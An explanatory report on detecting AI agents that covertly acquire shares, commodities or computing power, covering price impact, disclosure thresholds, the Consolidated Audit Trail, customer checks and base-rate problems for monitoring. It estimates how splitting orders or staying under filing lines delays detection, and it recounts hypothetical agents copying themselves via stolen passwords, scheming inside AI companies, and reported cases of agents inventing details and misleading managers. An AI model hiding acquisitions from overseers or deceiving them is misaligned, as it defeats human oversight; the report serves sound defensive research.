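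The same money would rent about 67,000 H100 chips for a year at the median price, or 0.4% of those running. If all the chips trade in one market, and a 1% rise in rents makes other customers use 0.2% less, this demand would raise rents by about 2%. But if only 1% of the chips are available by the hour, the agent would need two-fifths of that pool and probably couldn't get that much. It would have to negotiate with large providers, who would want to know who the customer was.

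### All the cases together

The confidence ratings are also judgements. "Medium" means the estimated price effect is probably right to within a factor of three, and "low" means it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Purchase | Amount | Time | Price effect | First signal likely to expose the buyer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, 1% of trading | 1.25%, $125 million | 1 year | 1–3% | Quarterly list of holdings | Medium |
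| One company, 5% of trading | 6.25%, $625 million | 1 year | 6–13% | Order flow within weeks, then a filing | Medium |
| One company, 10% of trading | 12.5%, $1.25 billion | 1 year | 10–25% | Order flow within days, then a filing | Medium |
| Whole US market, 1% of trading | 3%, $2.06 trillion | 1 year | 13–28% | Banks and brokers, then filings | Low |
| Small company, 10% of trading | 5%, $15 million | 1 year | 10–20% | Order flow within weeks, then the 5% filing | Low |
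| Gold | 15.5 tonnes, $2 billion | 2 days | About 0.1% | Dealer's identity check | Medium |
| Wheat | 8 million tonnes, $2 billion | 2 months | Up to 30% | Export sales report | Low |
| Computing power | 67,000 H100s, $2 billion | 1 year | 2%, or far more if few are for rent | Provider's customer checks | Low |

Price isn't the first signal in any row. The time for wheat assumes the pace of 1972.

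### If many copies buy the same thing

Suppose ten copies of an AI system each take 1% of the trading in the invented company. Under the square-root law, a copy that considered only its own orders would expect to raise the price by 3.2% over a year. But price impact depends on the copies' combined orders, which raise the price by 10%. Their combined stake also passes 5% after 100 trading days, compared with 1,000 for one copy alone, and if securities law treats them as acting together, someone must file a disclosure.

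Splitting the order among copies doesn't hide it from an observer who counts buys and sells either, because the copies' total imbalance is still that of a 10% buyer and shows within two days. But it does leave the observer unsure whether there is one buyer or ten. To find out from public trades, the observer would have to sort them by sender. Bouchaud and colleagues compare this to blind source separation, the problem of recovering individual signals from a mixture, such as single voices from a recording of a crowd.

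Copies that buy different companies don't crowd each other in any one stock. But if they spread across the whole market, the relevant multiplier is five or more instead of one or two. Copies also add spending money only if each brings its own, and the whole-market purchase would take a thousand copies with $2 billion each.

### If the agent has to sell later

An agent that wants votes in a company, or grain to use, may never need to sell, but one that is storing wealth will. In Bouchaud's theory, buying and then selling always costs money. The lasting part of the agent's effect on the price roughly cancels out, because selling pushes the price back down through the same levels that buying pushed it up through, but the agent pays for the temporary part both when it buys and when it sells.

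If the square-root law holds over a purchase that long, the buyer with 12.5% of the invented company pays on average 6.7% more than the starting price and later sells for 6.7% less than it otherwise could. It loses about $167 million on $1.25 billion. The buyer with 1.25% loses about $5 million, and the gold buyer loses about $4 million.

Selling the shares at the same pace would take as long as buying them did, which gives observers a second year to notice. An agent that needed its money within a week could not sell 12.5% of the company discreetly, since that equals 25 days of the company's entire trading volume. If the agent had rented computing power instead of buying shares, it would have nothing to sell.

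Market prices therefore overstate a large buyer's gains. If the whole-market purchase raised prices by 15%, the agent would have a paper profit of about 7%, which would disappear as it sold.

### When money is the limit

Two billion dollars is 0.24% of one day's trading in US shares. An agent with that much money would spend it all in about an hour and a half if it took 1% of all trading. If it instead took 1% of the trading in 16 companies like the invented company for a year, it would end up with 1.25% of each, well below the 5% that triggers a filing, and would have raised their prices by 1–3%. A quarterly list might show the whole portfolio, but it would look like one ordinary fund among many.

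An agent of this size that will accept any widely traded asset is limited by its money, not by the need for secrecy. Secrecy becomes the limit when it wants a lot of one particular thing. A stake reaches the 5% disclosure line at $500 million in the invented company and at $15 million in the small one. Wheat sales of 100,000 tonnes or more in a single day must be reported, and that much wheat costs about $25 million.

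Secrecy constrains an agent with less money even less in large markets. METR's imagined rogue agents earn about $300 million a year from scams. Invested evenly over the year, that is $1.2 million per trading day, which would be 2.4% of the trading in the invented company but less than two millionths of all US share trading.

An agent would take a long time to grow large enough for secrecy to matter across the whole market. If it started with $2 billion and doubled its money every year, it would need ten years to reach $2 trillion. Borrowing would be faster, as it was for Archegos, but it would give lenders a reason to ask what else the agent owned.

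## What monitoring for power-seeking can use besides prices

In most of those estimates, a filing, dealer, bank or cloud provider would identify the buyer. Several other records also link purchases to names, but few are public.

| Record | What it captures | Who can read it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders for US shares and listed options, under a customer code | The SEC, FINRA and the exchanges | 2 to 6 days after the trade |
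| Broker's customer file | Who opened the account | The broker, and regulators who ask | At opening for the broker, about 10 business days for regulators |
| Suspicious activity report | Payments and trades that look like crime | US Treasury and law enforcement | Usually within 30 days of the bank noticing |
| US ownership register | Owners of some foreign companies | Mainly law enforcement | Usually within 30 days of registration |
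| EU ownership registers | People who own about a quarter or more of a company | Officials, banks and people with a recognised reason | Varies by country |

All of these would lead to the person or company that an AI agent was acting through, not to the agent itself.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the closest thing the US has to a full record of who trades what. It tracks each order from the broker through every venue until it trades or the customer cancels it. Regulators proposed the CAT after the "flash crash" of 2010, when US shares briefly lost almost $1 trillion in value and regulators had to piece together the cause. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

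The customer code is the most useful part for finding a hidden buyer. A broker scrambles the customer's tax number, and a separate system scrambles the result again. The same customer should get the same code at every broker, so a regulator could add up one company's purchases through ten brokers, which no bank could do for Archegos. A buyer that trades through ten companies would still have ten codes, and the SEC acknowledges that one foreign customer may have several.

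The CAT no longer holds customers' names. In January 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to delete them, including the names of people authorised to trade for somebody else, which were the closest the database came to recording who controlled an account. A regulator who wants a name now has to ask the broker, which normally takes up to 10 business days. Corrected trade data take six days, so finding the name of the customer behind a trade can take about three weeks. That is fast enough to catch a purchase that lasts a year, provided something prompts the regulator to ask.

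Registration as a large trader might prompt that question. Anyone who trades at least $20 million of US shares in a day or $200 million in a month must register with the SEC, and similar thresholds apply to the number of shares. An agent that spent $2 billion on US shares within ten calendar months would reach the monthly threshold at least once, and the person or company responsible for its trading would have to register. The SEC has asked whether to raise both dollar amounts fivefold. If it did, only a buyer who spent the $2 billion within two calendar months would be certain to reach the monthly threshold.

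EU rules go further in requiring investment firms, when they report a trade to their regulator, to identify the person or computer algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision. The requirement doesn't cover algorithms that the firm's customers run, so trades by an agent using an ordinary customer account would still appear to be the account owner's.

The CAT's future is unsettled. A federal appeals court struck down its funding plan in July 2025 but left the database intact (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement, which splits the cost evenly among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). The American Securities Association, an industry group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities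 have challenged that plan too, and twelve members of Congress backed them (*Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*, 2026).

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to run the database itself, with money from Congress. Brokers would keep reporting much the same data, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The 29 exchanges and associations that now run the database would lose that role, and the public can comment until January 25, 2027 (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). If the SEC adopts the plan, its ability to trace a hidden buyer will depend partly on budget votes in Congress.

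### Customer checks and suspicious payments

US brokers must verify who their customers are. When a company opens an account, the broker generally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it. These checks establish who is legally responsible for the account, but not who or what will choose the trades. If an operator opened an account so that its agent could do an authorised job, all its answers would be true, and the broker would have little reason to object if the agent later bought three times what the job required.

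The checks also have gaps. As of September 2025, the SEC had still not finalized a rule on its agenda that would make investment advisers identify their customers, according to the Federal Register's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2025).

AI agents can already handle some of the paperwork. In the CRUX project, researchers asked an agent to publish an iPhone app, and it succeeded for about $1,000 with one unnecessary human intervention. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and that nobody noticed until the researchers read its logs. Brokers check identity more strictly than an app store checks a phone number, so the case is stronger evidence that an agent may invent details than that it could pass a broker's checks.

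Banks and brokers must also report suspected crimes to the US Treasury, and are not allowed to tell the customer. They file more than four million of these reports a year. METR's imagined agents, which fund themselves through email scams, would risk being reported because their victims complain and their income has no lawful source. An agent that spent its operator's money on the sort of thing the account was opened for would probably never be reported.

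### Company-ownership registers

If the buyer is an unfamiliar company, an investigator would want to know who owns it. In 2024 the US began collecting ownership information from most small companies, about 32 million of them, in a non-public register. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. Even the police can no longer use the register to find out who owns a Delaware company that has suddenly started buying land or chips, though the company's bank may know.

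A 2018 EU law opened ownership registers to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this violated owners' privacy, and several countries then closed their registers to the public. Under a 2024 law, people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists investigating money laundering, can still get access. It is unclear whether a group looking for a misbehaving AI would qualify. The UK's register remains public.

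Such a register might have saved federal officials months of searching for Flannery Associates' backers. But it can only identify a human owner, who might know exactly what an AI agent was doing with the company, or might have agreed to be named as its owner and never looked at it again.

### Looking for the agent instead of its purchases

Some researchers would search for traces of the AI system itself. For the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI deployment and open-source intelligence, which is the analysis of publicly available information. They considered an agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources, and also one that stays inside an institution and gradually exceeds its job. They listed 12 traces that such systems might leave, and rated how feasible each would be to monitor and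 how much it would reveal. Five of them are:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post of an AI misbehaving | High | High |
| Network traffic to AI providers | Medium | High |
| Unexpected copies or outside connections | Low without regulatory access | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and filings | High | Medium |
| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

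Bollinger and colleagues put the most weight on traffic to AI providers, which they call the most reliable structural detection point now available. An agent that depends on one of the most capable models has to contact a provider's servers every time it reasons, and only a few cloud companies run such servers. Monitoring this traffic would miss an agent that ran a downloaded model on its own hardware.

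It is also unclear who could watch this traffic. Bollinger and colleagues write that their three main methods don't depend on cooperation from AI companies. But they accept that many of the most revealing records are private, and their interviewees warned that a rogue agent's computing use is hard to distinguish from ordinary automated traffic. Their infrastructure chapter draws on only four of the interviews. The traffic method therefore looks more promising for the providers, or for a regulator who can question them, than for outsiders.

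Bollinger and colleagues treat financial records as a supplement to other evidence, useful mainly for showing odd bills and unusual purchases of computing power. They estimate that a very active agent might generate only about $75 worth of output a day, or $27,000 a year, which is an ordinary bill for a small business. None of their 12 traces is a market price. They rate inhuman pace as a weak clue, and it would be weaker still in share trading, where computers place most orders.

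The study took a small team twelve weeks, and the list remains untested because nobody has confirmed a case of an AI escaping human control. However, people have reported many cases of lesser misbehaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It kept only posts with a screenshot or a link to the conversation, scored the plausible ones out of nine, and removed duplicates. That left 698 incidents that scored at least five, in which AI systems had, for example, ignored direct instructions, evaded safeguards or lied to users.

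Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion can't easily explain the whole increase. Greater use of AI agents might explain it, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted incidents, not the rate per conversation. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

Posted transcripts would reveal an agent's excessive buying only if a user saw it and complained in public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also suggest that signs of market manipulation might identify agents raising money in secret, but they didn't test this. This method would work better against an agent that manipulated prices for profit than against one that tried to avoid moving them.

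### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a regulator combined all these records into one test for accounts that an AI is using to acquire more than it should. The test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts. Suppose also that one large account in 10,000 is of concern. These numbers are invented, and the first two are probably generous. With a million accounts, the test does this:

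| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. If each took a working day to check, one analyst would need about 40 years to check them all.

Catching more of the bad accounts barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the test caught all 100, under 1% of its alarms would be correct, because innocent accounts so heavily outnumber bad ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

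A second test of the same quality, applied only to the flagged accounts, would leave 81 accounts of concern and about 100 innocent ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests react to steady buying in one direction, they will flag the same index funds.

Starting with a smaller group also helps. If the regulator knew which accounts AI agents ran, and one in 100 of those was of concern, 48% of the accounts the original test flagged would be of concern. Even in the full population, a flagged account is about 89 times as likely as an average one to be of concern. The test would therefore be a reasonable way to choose which accounts to investigate, but a flag alone would be a very poor reason to freeze one.

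### Why trades don't reveal a purpose

Better analysis of trades won't fix this. Suppose three buyers each acquire 10,000 shares of the invented company a day for a year. One is an index fund investing its customers' savings, another is a corporation that wants a stake in a supplier, and the third is an AI agent that was told by its operator to buy 500,000 shares but has bought 2.5 million.

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a buyer is of concern:

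$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the buyer is of concern}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it is innocent}}$$

In the regulator's test the fraction was 90, because 90% of the accounts of concern set off an alarm and 1% of the innocent ones did. An alarm therefore raised the odds that an account was of concern from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. If all three buyers place the same trades, the fraction is 1, and the odds don't change however many trades the regulator collects.

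A regulator could rule out some buyers using what is publicly known about them. An index fund buys many companies in known proportions, and a corporation may have announced its plans. But that would still leave pension funds, rich families and many others who buy steadily without saying so.

The agent's operator can detect the extra buying by comparing the 500,000 shares the agent was instructed to buy with the 2.5 million in the account, which takes no market data or statistics. The operator should get the account total from the broker rather than the agent, because GPT-4 misled its manager about a trade in Apollo Research's test. This check works only if somebody wrote down a limit, and it fails if the operator wanted the extra shares or if nobody is supervising the agent any more.

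### Power gathered inside an AI company

Besides diverting computing power, an agent inside an AI company could gain access and influence there. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when companies use their most advanced systems internally, perhaps long before outsiders know they exist. They worry most that a company might unknowingly hand much of its AI research to a system covertly pursuing its own goals. The system could then build up access and resources through that work.

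Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent in a company's research department asks for more computing power, and each request looks legitimate. Over several weeks, it uses stolen passwords to copy itself to outside servers. By the time staff notice the unusual consumption and try to isolate the agent, other copies are already running. Only the company's own logs would have recorded the early steps.

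Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test systems for such scheming before using them internally, and set rules for who may use them and why. They also want a technical team to monitor internal use, a board to oversee it, and companies to share key safety information with governments. They base their case on scenarios and comparisons with other dangerous industries, because little is public about how AI companies use their own systems. ROME's mining and METR's finding that models could start small rogue deployments have since made these scenarios more concrete.

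A system can also gain power because people stop checking it. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that lets an AI manage its supplies. The AI makes more and more of the purchasing decisions itself and explains each one plausibly, until the ministry can't easily overrule it. The purchases would appear in public records as the ministry's own. Bollinger and colleagues consider this drift a nearer danger than an escaped agent because it requires no new abilities. A monitor would have to watch the staff as well as the system, for instance by counting how often they reject its advice.

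Stix and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company's leaders could use such systems to gain extreme power for themselves. The AI might then be doing what it was told, so tests for scheming would not detect a problem.

### For and against more reporting by name

Supporters of the CAT argue that it helps the SEC spot anomalies and fraud (ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025)). Archegos and the 1972 grain deal support the general idea, because in both cases nobody could see the total purchases. Reporting by name would let someone see the total in markets that have no equivalent of the CAT, such as gold and computing power.

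The CAT's cost is small compared with the amount of trading. Its 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly 76 cents for every million dollars of US shares traded, based on trading of $824 billion a day. But in 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost $55.8 million a year, and the exchanges first budgeted $248 million for 2025. These figures leave out what brokers spend preparing their reports.

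Privacy is the more serious objection. Citadel Securities called the CAT "Orwellian" in its lawsuit. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, described it as "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to government surveillance and foreign hackers. Randall reports that a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data strengthened calls to remove investors' identities. A leak could also tip off rivals about large orders. If a test like the one above used named records, it would expose about 111 innocent investors to scrutiny for each account it correctly flagged.

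More reporting might also miss the worst cases, since people who knowingly front for an agent could lie in those reports too. It would work better against an agent that overbuys in an account its operator opened honestly.

One compromise is to leave customers' names with the brokers but let regulators get them faster. The SEC has asked whether an automated system should handle its requests for names. A regulator could then follow a customer through the data by code and get the name only when there was a specific reason. The wait might be much shorter than the current ten business days, and there would be no central list of names to steal.

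Regulators could also ask customers to declare which accounts AI agents run, much as EU investment firms already identify their own algorithms. An escaped agent would be very unlikely to declare its accounts, but an honest operator would have little reason to refuse. The declarations would give regulators the smaller group in which a test like the one above works far better.
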